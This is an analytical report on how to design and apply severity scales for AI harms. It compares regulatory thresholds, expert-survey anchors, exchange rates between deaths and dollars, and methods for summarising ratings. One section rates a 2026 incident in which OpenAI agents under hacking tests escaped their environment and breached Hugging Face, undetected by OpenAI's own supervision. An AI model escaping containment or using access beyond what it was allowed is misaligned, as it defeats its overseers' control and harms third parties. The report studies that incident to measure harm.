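The "High" and "Critical" thresholds both start at thousands of casualties, although their names sound like two severity levels. They differ in what the model helps people do. A novice who used a "High" model to release a known virus could kill more people than an expert who used a "Critical" model to make a new virus that failed to spread.

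A company considers severity earlier, when it decides which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Testers therefore only need to measure how much the model helps with biological weapons, because the company has already judged that such weapons could kill thousands.

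If novices completed 20% of the steps in a difficult laboratory procedure with an internet search and 60% with a model, the result would show how much the model helped them. The number of deaths in an attack would also depend on which organism someone chose, whether the police noticed and how quickly doctors responded. A company that reports only "threshold reached" is making one assumption about all of these factors, that the outcome would be bad enough to matter. Publishing the scenario behind each threshold, with a rough range of casualties, would let outsiders check that assumption.

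Capability thresholds are least useful as a substitute for measuring harm when the harm requires no unusual ability. The chatbot Grok's flood of sexual deepfakes, for example, depended more on weak restrictions and a large audience than on a frontier capability. A company that watches only for dangerous capabilities could miss such an episode. Capability thresholds are more useful than victim counts for rare disasters that a model makes possible, because victims can be counted only after the disaster.

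### The same harm under three definitions

Hypothetical cases make the differences between the minimum thresholds easier to see. The SB 53 column shows whether the size and kind of harm meet that law's definition of catastrophic.

| What happens | SB 53 | EU "serious incident" | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's AI system misreads a scan and one patient dies | No | Yes | No |
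| A recruitment system unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity | No | Yes | No |
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 40 people | No | Probably | No |
| The nerve agent kills 60 people instead | Yes | Probably | No |
| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack destroys $5 billion of property | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model gives expert help with an engineered virus that kills 5,000 people | Yes | Probably | Yes |

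The EU entries for weapons are uncertain because the definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that answers a poisoner's questions may be working normally.

Under SB 53, neither the 40 deaths from the nerve agent nor the one from the misread scan counts as catastrophic, although the first case is far worse. Liability and criminal law still apply to both. But counting catastrophes would not show a California official whether AI accidents were getting worse, because the count would stay at zero even if the yearly toll rose from one death to 40. The official would need at least one more severity level below the catastrophic threshold, and another above it to distinguish the 60 deaths from the 5,000.

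## Choosing which harms to count and where each level begins

A regulator who wants levels below and above the legal thresholds has to choose which harms the scale covers, how far apart the levels are, and how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. The last choice is hard to avoid, because putting deaths and dollars in the same row of a table usually implies an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone intended one.

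### Which harms to include

The MIT incident tracker and the survey of 272 AI experts both use a list of harms that began at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed CSET's approach from a year of labelling about 100 AI incidents. They separate tangible harms, such as a broken arm or a lost salary, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harms, such as fear or loss of trust, which nobody can observe directly. Intangible harms can still have visible effects, such as medical bills. Hoffmann and Frase make this distinction because people agree more often on whether a tangible harm happened.

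*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that grades each incident on ten scales: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. For its tracker, MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13.

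Saeri and colleagues published a full table of anchors for the original ten, adapted from CSET and Mylius. Five of its columns, shortened, look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most | Noticeable bias at most | Slight irregularities at most |
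| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Data on up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Data on up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
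| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The types of harm that need their own column in a scale depend on how the scale will be used. In an earlier version of its tracker, MIT found only one incident with direct environmental damage above "negligible". A hospital grading its own AI incidents could drop the environmental column and lose almost nothing. But a government grading the effects of the whole industry would need it, because data centres' use of energy and water causes gradual damage that never appears as an incident.

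One event can also belong in several columns. CSET gives the example of a model that the Dutch Tax Authority used to detect welfare fraud. The model wrongly flagged thousands of families, many of whom fell into debt when their childcare benefits stopped. It flagged immigrant families disproportionately because it treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The debt is a financial loss and the disproportionate flagging is differential treatment, so a rater should grade both. But raters should count each loss only once. If a cyberattack wrecks a $3 million turbine, the scale's instructions need to specify whether the $3 million goes under property or financial loss.

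The designer also has to decide how directly an AI system must have caused a harm for it to count. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. In CSET's example of a harm that fails this test, a child runs up a bill by dialling random digits on a phone that happens to contain an AI assistant. The designer must also decide whether to include knock-on harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes automation causing mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. A scale for incident reports can reasonably stop at the first effect, because investigators can rarely trace the second, but a scale for forecasts should include both, since the second could be worse.

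If a list of harms leaves out a type of victim, harm to that victim looks small. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the risk to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten harm columns covered harm to an AI system. They told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the risk's low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. They think the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

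### Harms that are hard to count

Hoffmann and Frase describe a child who cries after seeing a violent video on YouTube. A bystander can see the video and the crying, but not the harm itself, which could also happen to a child who doesn't cry. Reasonable people often disagree about whether such a harm occurred, and will disagree at least as much about its severity level. Mylius found that the tool's ratings differed from a person's more often in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

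CSET's labelling forms avoid the problem by recording only whether a harm occurred. One question on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Annotator 1* page is whether an incident violated human rights, civil liberties, civil rights or democratic norms. For discrimination, according to the database's *CSETv1 Annotator 3* page, annotators should answer "yes" only on clear evidence and "unsure" if accounts conflict. This keeps guesses out of the data, but a landlord's software that rejects one tenant because of her religion gets the same "yes" as a national system that rejects a million tenants because of theirs.

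The expert survey's table grades discrimination mostly with adjectives. "Systemic" discrimination is level 2, "institutionalized" discrimination is level 3, and "systemic oppression" is level 4. Two careful raters could read the same court judgment and choose different levels, because the discrimination column contains nothing to count. The privacy column, by contrast, includes a number of victims.

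The best fix is to replace the adjectives with facts an investigator could check. For a benefits algorithm, these might be how many people lost payments, for how long, and whether an appeal restored them. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* on risk consequences partly does this. For access to government services, its lowest level is a brief technical problem that staff fix quickly. The next is a limited, reversible problem that makes access difficult for some people.

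Harms to elections and courts can have similar anchors, such as whether officials had to rerun a vote and whether they could. For psychological harm, a rater could use months of treatment or time off work, and count a suicide as a death. These measures miss people who never see a doctor, so a scale that uses them will understate psychological harm in places where treatment is expensive.

A public scale should include intangible harms, even if leaving them out would make the remaining ratings more consistent. Many of the AI harms that people have already suffered are wrongful accusations, biased decisions and humiliating fake images, and a scale without intangible harms would rate most of these cases as zero. It is better to give such harms fewer levels than to omit them. If raters can tell a brief denial of rights from a lasting one but can't reliably divide either any further, the column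 should have two levels and leave the other cells blank.

### Number affected, intensity, duration and reversibility

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates two of the ways a harm can be bad, its scope and its intensity. Scope runs from personal and local to global, then to harms that affect many generations or almost all future ones. Intensity, which Bostrom calls severity, can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A stolen bank card is personal and endurable, a fatal misdiagnosis is personal and crushing, and human extinction is crushing for all future generations.

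The grid can record an outage in which ten million people each lose an hour and a surgical robot's error that blinds one patient without ranking them, as a single scale must. Multiplying scope by intensity would rank them, but the result depends entirely on how many lost hours equal one person's sight, and few people would trust a figure for that. Many designers consider the number of people affected only when comparing harms of similar intensity, so no quantity of lost hours outranks a death. This fits most people's intuitions, but it is harder to defend when the minor harm is large enough to cause deaths indirectly.

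Duration raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one faulty system stops benefits to 1,000 families for a week, and another stops them to 10 families for two years. The totals are almost the same, at 7,000 and 7,300 family-days. But most families can get through a week by borrowing or paying a bill late, while families who go two years without support may lose their homes. A scale based on total days would rate the two failures about equally. Counting only people who lost support for longer than some fixed period, such as three months, would reflect the difference but leave out the 1,000 families altogether.

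Designers handle reversibility less consistently than any other dimension. In the expert survey's table, reversibility helps set the level for environmental damage, which rises from reversible to partly reversible harm and then to the extinction of species. The levels for infrastructure damage depend instead on geographical extent, and those for physical harm on the number of deaths. According to Chin, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that help companies choose which systemic risks to consider. Grey and Segerie classify the worst outcomes by whether humanity eventually recovers, calling them catastrophic if it does and existential if it does not.

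Moving a harm up a level because it is irreversible makes more sense for types of harm that are only sometimes irreversible, such as data leaks. People can change a leaked password, but neither they nor their children can change a leaked genome, so two leaks that affect the same number of people could deserve different levels. Moving every irreversible harm up a level would be a mistake. Death is always irreversible, so an anchor that counts deaths already includes permanence.

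A practical scale can set the level by number affected and intensity, and record duration and reversibility beside it. A label such as "level 2, permanent" gives readers more information than "level 2" and adds little work for the rater. Grading every dimension of harm would be impractical. Chin cites earlier work that lists eleven, including geographic scale, recurrence and timeframe. Even with only three steps on each, there would be 177,147 possible combinations, too many for a committee to assign a level to each.

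### How far apart to set the levels

The nuclear scale has roughly tenfold steps. The steps between the six Harm Severity Levels, the Fibonacci-based scale described near the beginning, widen instead. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. If F(8) = 21 is the eighth, the top of level *n*, in deaths, is

F(8) × F(9) × … × F(*n* + 7)

Under the formula, level 6 would end at about 117 billion deaths, many times the number of people alive, so the top level has no upper limit in practice. The published table starts level 1 at a single death and rounds the boundaries between levels to 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths.

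A scale with equal steps makes a useful comparison. By a quirk of the Fibonacci numbers, multiplying by 55 each time reaches almost exactly the same final boundary:

| Boundary between levels | Widening steps (deaths) | Multiplied by | Equal steps of 55 (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| 2 and 3 | 714 | 34 | 3,025 |
| 3 and 4 | 39,270 | 55 | 166,375 |
| 4 and 5 | 3,495,030 | 89 | 9,150,625 |
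| 5 and 6 | 503,284,320 | 144 | 503,284,375 |

Both versions have six levels and cover the same range, but the one with widening steps distinguishes more finely among smaller disasters. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would be level 2 with equal steps, along with a plane crash that killed 60. Widening steps keep the crash at level 2 but put the attacks at level 3, as in the scale's own examples.

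The designers say the steps widen to reflect how AI's effects can cascade through society, from local incidents to global threats. Such cascades are a reason to expect some very large harms, but they don't explain why the steps should grow from 34 to 55 to 89. The designers also chose the starting point in the sequence so that the boundaries would fall in useful places, so the formula expresses their judgment but doesn't independently support it.

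There are better reasons to make levels wider as harm increases. Small disasters are far more common than large ones, so fine distinctions at the bottom of the scale sort more cases. Estimates also get rougher as the harm grows. Anyone can count the dead after a bus crash, but two competent forecasters could easily differ tenfold on how many people an engineered virus would kill. If each level spans a factor of ten, a tenfold disagreement always puts the forecasters in different levels. If a level spans a factor of 144, the same disagreement does so only about 46% of the time, assuming the lower estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within the level on a logarithmic scale.

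The drawback is at the top of the scale, where Level 5 runs from 3.5 million deaths to 500 million. An epidemic that killed 4 million people would share a level with one that killed 400 million. This hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release a model, because either outcome would be intolerable, but a health ministry that plans for pandemics would need to split the level.

However the levels are spaced, every possible amount needs one, but the expert survey's table leaves gaps. Its "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and its "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. The property column has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They originally set the start of "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed that this was too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They raised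 it to $100 billion without also raising the top of "severe", which would have closed the gap.

### How many dollars equal a death

Dividing the money at a threshold by the deaths at the same threshold shows how the two compare. The results differ enormously:

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
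| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Harm Severity Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 to 3.5 million | $10 million to $35 trillion | $10 million |
| Harm Severity Level 4, as printed | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| Harm Severity Level 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| Expert survey, levels 3 and 4 | 1 and 100 | $1 million and $100 million | $1 million |
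| Expert survey, level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

For comparison, US government agencies generally value each prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule.

Some of the spread comes from what looks like a misprint. The Harm Severity Levels scale starts from death thresholds and converts them into equally bad amounts of other harms. Four of the six levels use $10 million per death. At that rate, level 4 should begin at $400 billion, not $40 billion. One of the scale's own examples supports the higher figure. Hurricane Katrina is listed as level 3, but its damage of about $125 billion is well into level 4 on the printed numbers.

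The unemployment row contains a clearer error. At most levels, about 300 people out of work for a year or more are equivalent to one death. Level 4 begins at 12 million people, but level 5 begins at only 15,000, when the usual rate would give about one billion. Anyone who copies the table should correct both cells first. Otherwise, a rater who follows it literally will put 15,000 people out of work for a year at the same level as the Second World War.

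The low figure at level 6 has a different cause. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion, several times all the wealth in the world. The designers had to choose a smaller amount or leave the cell empty. An empty cell would have been more accurate, because no purely financial loss can be as bad as half a billion deaths.

No such limit explains the top of the expert survey's table. Level 5 begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, but at the lower levels' rate of $1 million per death, it would begin at $1 trillion. As a result, a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is "catastrophic", while 900,000 deaths are only "severe" if the rater looks at deaths alone. At the original $10 billion floor, the rate would have been $10,000 per death.

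When an expert in the survey gives a risk a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome, they may be imagining a million deaths or a financial loss that the world would recover from in a few years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line. They also suspect that permanent authoritarian rule is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

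Mylius is more cautious and claims no equivalence between levels in different categories, so a privacy harm and a physical harm can both be level 4 without being equally severe. This is a good basis for a scale as long as its users publish a separate level for each kind of harm and don't combine them. But people who want to know how bad an incident was will usually take the highest level, as nuclear officials do, and that level means little unless the same number represents similar severity in every category. In the survey's table, for example, a leak of two million people's data is level 4, one level above a crash that kills 90.

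A designer who wants a single overall level should therefore publish the exchange rates between harms and work out every threshold from them. People can reasonably object to putting a price on a death, but a table with columns for deaths and dollar losses implies one anyway, and readers can challenge a published rate more easily than one they have to calculate themselves. The stronger objection is that losing the same amount of money harms some people more than others. A $10,000 loss that is trivial to a bank could ruin a family, so a scale should count people who lose their livelihood separately from the total money lost.

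### An illustrative five-level scale

The scale below shows how these choices fit together for an imagined regulator that receives reports about every kind of AI system. It is an illustration, and no authority or company uses it.

Level 2 begins with one person killed or permanently disabled, which is close to the EU's floor for a serious incident. Levels 3, 4 and 5 begin at 50, 5,000 and one million people. The thresholds for other harms follow from three exchange rates. One death or permanent disability counts the same as $10 million, and the same as 300 people losing their livelihood for a year or more, as in the Harm Severity Levels. Exposing one person's sensitive data counts the same as $100, the rate implied by level 4 of the expert survey's table, where one million people's data matches $100 million.

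| Level | Killed or permanently disabled | Financial and property loss | Without income, benefits or ability to work for a year or more | Sensitive data exposed | Elections and courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Nobody | Under $10 million | Under 300 people | Under 100,000 people | Officials correct an error before a vote or judgment |
| 2. Serious | 1 to 49 | $10 million to under $500 million | 300 to 14,999 | 100,000 to under 5 million | Officials must rerun a local election or reopen a group of court cases |
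| 3. Major | 50 to 4,999 | $500 million to under $50 billion | 15,000 to under 1.5 million | 5 million to under 500 million | Officials must rerun a national election |
| 4. Extreme | 5,000 to 999,999 | $50 billion to under $10 trillion | 1.5 million to under 300 million | 500 million or more | One country loses free elections or independent courts |
| 5. Global | 1 million or more | $10 trillion or more | 300 million or more | (not used) | Many countries lose them, with no realistic way back |

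The data column stops at level 4 because level 5 would need 100 billion victims. The last column will cause the most arguments because its levels rest on judgment alone, with no fixed way to convert its harms into those in the other columns. Counting a permanent disability as equal to a death is also crude, but it means raters don't have to rank one injury against another.

On this scale, the death of the patient whose scan an AI system misreads is level 2, the 60 deaths from the nerve agent are level 3, and the 5,000 deaths from the virus are level 4. The $150 billion cyberattack and the 900,000 deaths, which are in the wrong order in the survey's table, are also both level 4. A rater would write "permanent" beside the level if the victims can't recover what they lost. At level 5 the rater would also record the estimated number of deaths, because that level ranges from a pandemic that kills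 a million people to human extinction.

Open exchange rates also let a rater add up different harms before choosing a level. Suppose an attack on a power grid kills 40 people, does $400 million of damage and leaves 10,000 people without work for a year. Each harm alone is level 2. Converted into deaths, they are 40, 40 and about 33, which add up to about 113, or level 3. This sum is valid because it adds amounts of harm, not level numbers. The result depends on the rates. If the regulator valued a death at $5 million, the $400 million of damage would be enough for level 3 by itself.

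The scale still handles some harms badly. When the chatbot Grok generated sexual deepfakes of real people, most of the victims probably kept their jobs, so they would not be counted in the livelihoods column. The regulator could add a column for the number of people depicted, but it would also have to decide how many victims are as bad as one death. A case with 200,000 victims would be level 3 if that number were 1,000, but level 2 if it were 10,000.

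## Rating a case and summarising many ratings

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the illustrative scale above. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. There are no reports of injuries and the known damage is modest, but one investigator saw the event as a long step towards an AI takeover. A rater has to consider separately the harm the agents did, the harm they could credibly have done, and what the event suggests about later agents.

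### Rating the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had rebuilt the affected machines and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but it did not yet know whether the agents had reached customers' data.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) explains that the public account changed as more evidence came in. Hugging Face later identified five customer datasets whose names and files, according to Dubach, suggested a link to the test the agents were taking. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also got into four accounts on other services, but that OpenAI had found nothing else as severe.

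On the illustrative scale, the harm done comes out as follows:

| Type of harm | Evidence | Level | Confidence | Level 2 would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent disability | No reports of any | 1 | High | One victim |
| Financial and property loss | Rebuilt machines, new credentials, staff time | 1 | Medium | $10 million |
| Lost livelihoods | No reports of any | 1 | High | 300 people |
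| Sensitive data | Five customer datasets, apparently about the test | 1 | Medium | Data on 100,000 people |
| Elections and courts | No connection | 1 | High | A rerun local election |

The financial entry is an estimate, because Hugging Face's disclosure gives no cost. If 100 engineers spent a full month on the response at $25,000 each, it would cost $2.5 million. That is a quarter of the minimum for level 2, so the harm done is level 1.

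The same bill gets a different level on the expert survey's table, so a level means little unless the rater also names the scale. On that table, financial losses reach level 3 at $1 million. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible, so a bill of $2.5 million would make the whole break-in level 3. A bill of $750,000 would make it level 2.

Rating credible harm takes more judgment. According to Dubach, the agents reached production systems and a few source-code repositories, and obtained permission to read and change files. The worst credible outcome is probably that they altered software that other companies then installed. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean. For scale, the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and did about $10 billion of damage, which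 would be level 3.

There are reasons to doubt that this break-in could have gone so far. The agents were looking for test answers, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini said they only simulated the destructive cloud commands they issued. But KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so OpenAI's supervision was not working as a safeguard. A rater would want to know how many independent controls remained to stop the agents from using their permissions to alter a package that customers would install. Until someone establishes that, "level 3, low confidence" is a reasonable entry for credible harm.

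The record should then show both level 1 for harm done and level 3 for credible harm, because an average of level 2 would describe neither.

Others have judged the event much more gravely. Globaia quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A takeover would be level 5. In a letter to OpenAI, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that its products may pose "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". Both statements are mainly about what such agents might do next, so they concern risk. They may justify acting quickly, but they shouldn't raise the severity rating of what happened in July, because a database of past harm would then gradually fill with forecasts.

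Confidence needs its own entry because most of the evidence comes from the two companies involved, and both would rather report little harm. Dubach points out that a finding of no bulk copying covers only the logs that investigators reviewed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that nobody has confirmed whether some of the agents' attempts succeeded. Outside checks help, and OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of the impact and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the models behaved.

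New evidence could still raise the level of the harm done. Costs above $10 million or a leak of 100,000 people's records would make it level 2, and an undetected tampered package could make it level 3. The agents' roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed, don't affect the level, and neither does the fact that no person directed the attack.

### How well raters agree

Machines have also rated the break-in. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and explains its labels with AI-generated text. On 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure and stated that the agents had stolen no customer data. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) listed disruption and data exfiltration (copying data out).

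Many people would not call a site for sharing AI models critical infrastructure. That label could decide the rating, because the expert survey's table puts a "critical service failure" at level 3. The first entry also has a "severity" field, but it contains only "AI incident", which is a type of event, not a level.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate incidents because there are too many reports to rate by hand. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyzes the tracker's June 2026 data, which contained 1,498 incidents with 30 severity ratings each. In the 2025 version that Mylius describes, the model first summarized the reports and listed the harms, then rated each harm from that list alone. Mylius separated these steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also saved a short reason for each decision,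 so a reader who disagreed could see where the model went wrong.

In spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents may have had a rating one or two points away from a person's, and a few were further off. MIT has since improved the tool. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tool now agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. MIT gives no figure and describes the article with the evidence as forthcoming, so the 20% is the only published number, and it applies to an older version of the tool.

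Matching human experts is also a modest standard if the experts often disagree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because the reports were incomplete. A language model reading the same reports has the same problem.

Even a published percentage could mislead. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1, which is 78%. Suppose two raters never read the reports and each handed out a 1 at random in 78% of cases. They would still agree on that rating about 61% of the time (0.78 × 0.78). Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

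kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the tool and a person agreed on 80% of incidents and would have agreed on 61% by chance, kappa would be 0.19 / 0.39, or about 0.49, which is only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Weighted kappa suits severity levels better because it treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 as worse than one between levels 1 and 2. MIT could publish weighted kappa for each type of harm, since the tool does worse on harms that depend on wording.

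Mistakes matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few cases. Only 10 incidents have the highest rating for direct financial harm. If the tool wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the others, it would add about 15 false catastrophes to the 10 real ones. People can't check all 44,940 ratings, but they can easily check every incident at the top level before anyone quotes the total.

### What the 272 experts were estimating

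Saeri and colleagues surveyed human experts about the future using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their ratings. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Participants rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

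For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of reaching the catastrophic level within five years, even with cost-effective safeguards.

The survey's levels don't match the tracker's, because the tracker rates one incident at a time, while experts in the survey had to consider all the harm a risk might cause over five years. A thousand frauds that cost $200,000 each would be a thousand level 2 incidents in the tracker, but together they would cost $200 million, which is level 4 on the survey's table.

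Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined probability from the 18 risks that had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. They didn't ask about the combined probability, and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But some of them may be the same event. For example, a virus designed with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If all the catastrophes coincided, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one.

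Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The gap is partly due to different definitions, since a catastrophe could require 800 million deaths in those tournaments but only one million in the survey.

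The anchors are another source of doubt, besides the uneven exchange rates between deaths and dollars. Only six people tested them before the survey. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts can picture a catastrophic cyberattack more easily than a catastrophic but gradual social change, and they suggest a separate Delphi study just to agree on a scale. Harm to AI systems had no column of its own, and they left it out of their main charts.

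### What an average hides

The survey's "mean severity" is its most misleading figure because it weights each level's number by its probability, which makes it a measure of risk. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean of 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. With safeguards, those chances fell to 12% and 7%.

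The calculation also treats all four steps between levels as equal. Suppose one percentage point of probability moves from level 5 down to level 4, and another moves from level 3 up to level 4. The mean doesn't change. But in the survey's table, level 3 begins at one casualty, level 4 at about 100 and level 5 at a million. If each outcome fell at the bottom of its level and all the casualties were deaths, the shift down would prevent about 10,000 expected deaths and the shift up would add about one.

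Two invented examples show how different distributions can have the same mean. Risk A has the same mean and chance of catastrophe as dangerous capabilities, and Risk B has the same as competitive dynamics. The other percentages are made up to fit these figures.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, negligible | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Level 2, minor | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Level 3, substantial | 27.0% | 25.0% |
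| Level 4, severe | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| Level 5, catastrophic | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Mean | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Median | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Chance of level 4 or worse | 52.5% | 55.6% |

If level 5 counts as 50 instead of 5, the means become 13.2 for A and 11.0 for B, so A is worse. If level 5 stays at 5 but level 4 counts as 4.9, on the assumption that severe harm is nearly as bad as catastrophic harm, the means become 3.77 for A and 3.84 for B, so B is worse. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the levels, so it provides no basis for choosing between these numberings.

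Averaging across experts also hides how much they disagree. A mean chance of 21.5% could come from a group who all said about 21.5%, or from one in which half said 1% and half said 42%. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should know whether the experts broadly agreed or the average falls between opposing views.

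### Alternatives to the mean

The safest way to summarise many ratings is to report the whole distribution, which takes five numbers instead of one. A bar divided into five colours is enough for most readers, and anyone who needs a different summary can calculate it from the five numbers.

When space is short, the share at or above a chosen level is a good substitute, because it uses only the order of the levels. But the choice of level can affect the comparison. Risk A looks worse than Risk B when only catastrophes are counted, but the order reverses when severe harm is included. An analyst should therefore choose the level before seeing the results, preferably one that matters to the decision, such as the level at which hospitals would run out of beds.

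If one risk has a larger share of its ratings at or above every level than another, it has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. For A and B, which risk has the larger share depends on the level, so anyone who ranks them has to say how much worse level 5 is than level 4.

Vei and colleagues proposed a single score, AIH, to rank harms without assuming distances between levels. They tested it on 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, and political and physical harms ranked as the most pressing. In that test they ranked groups of victims by severity instead of grading each injury, so the score depended on who suffered the harm. The ranking of harms stayed stable when they reordered the victim groups.

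To calculate AIH for a set of ratings, an analyst plots the cumulative share of incidents along the horizontal axis and each level's rank, divided by the number of levels, up the vertical axis. The area under the line is the score. If a share f of the incidents falls at rank k out of M levels, that segment adds f × (2k − 1) / 2M to the area. Summing the segments gives

AIH = (mean rank − ½) / M

So the score is the mean in another form. Risks A and B both score (3.49 − 0.5) / 5, or about 0.60, so AIH doesn't distinguish them either. Renaming level 5 as level 50 leaves the score unchanged, but only because the formula always puts the ranks one step apart. Vei and colleagues note that AIH is a linear transformation of an older index based on average ranks. It conveniently puts scales with different numbers of levels on a range from 0 to 1, but it doesn't solve the problem of unequal steps.

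The 2026 follow-up, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied AIH to the MIT tracker and added measures of concentration. The tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, and the new measures combine all three. AIH and the concentration measures rank harms in nearly opposite orders. Malicious content has the highest AIH for direct harm (0.359) and the lowest concentration, while environmental harm has the lowest AIH (0.250) and the highest concentration.

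Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all its ratings are at level 1. The measures record how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels, but not which level they are concentrated at, so a type of harm whose incidents were all negligible would get the same score as one whose incidents were all catastrophic. The paper warns that high concentration doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, but it also suggests that the measures may help to identify harms that deserve closer attention. A regulator who used them that way would start with environmental harm, which had the mildest ratings.

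For a database of incidents, the number at or above each level is more useful than any of these scores. Suppose a country records 10 incidents in a year, all at level 3. The next year it also requires companies to report minor problems, and it receives 10 reports at level 3 and 90 at level 1. The mean falls from 3 to 1.2, but the number at level 3 or above stays at 10 because serious incidents are as frequent as before.

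## Combining severity with likelihood

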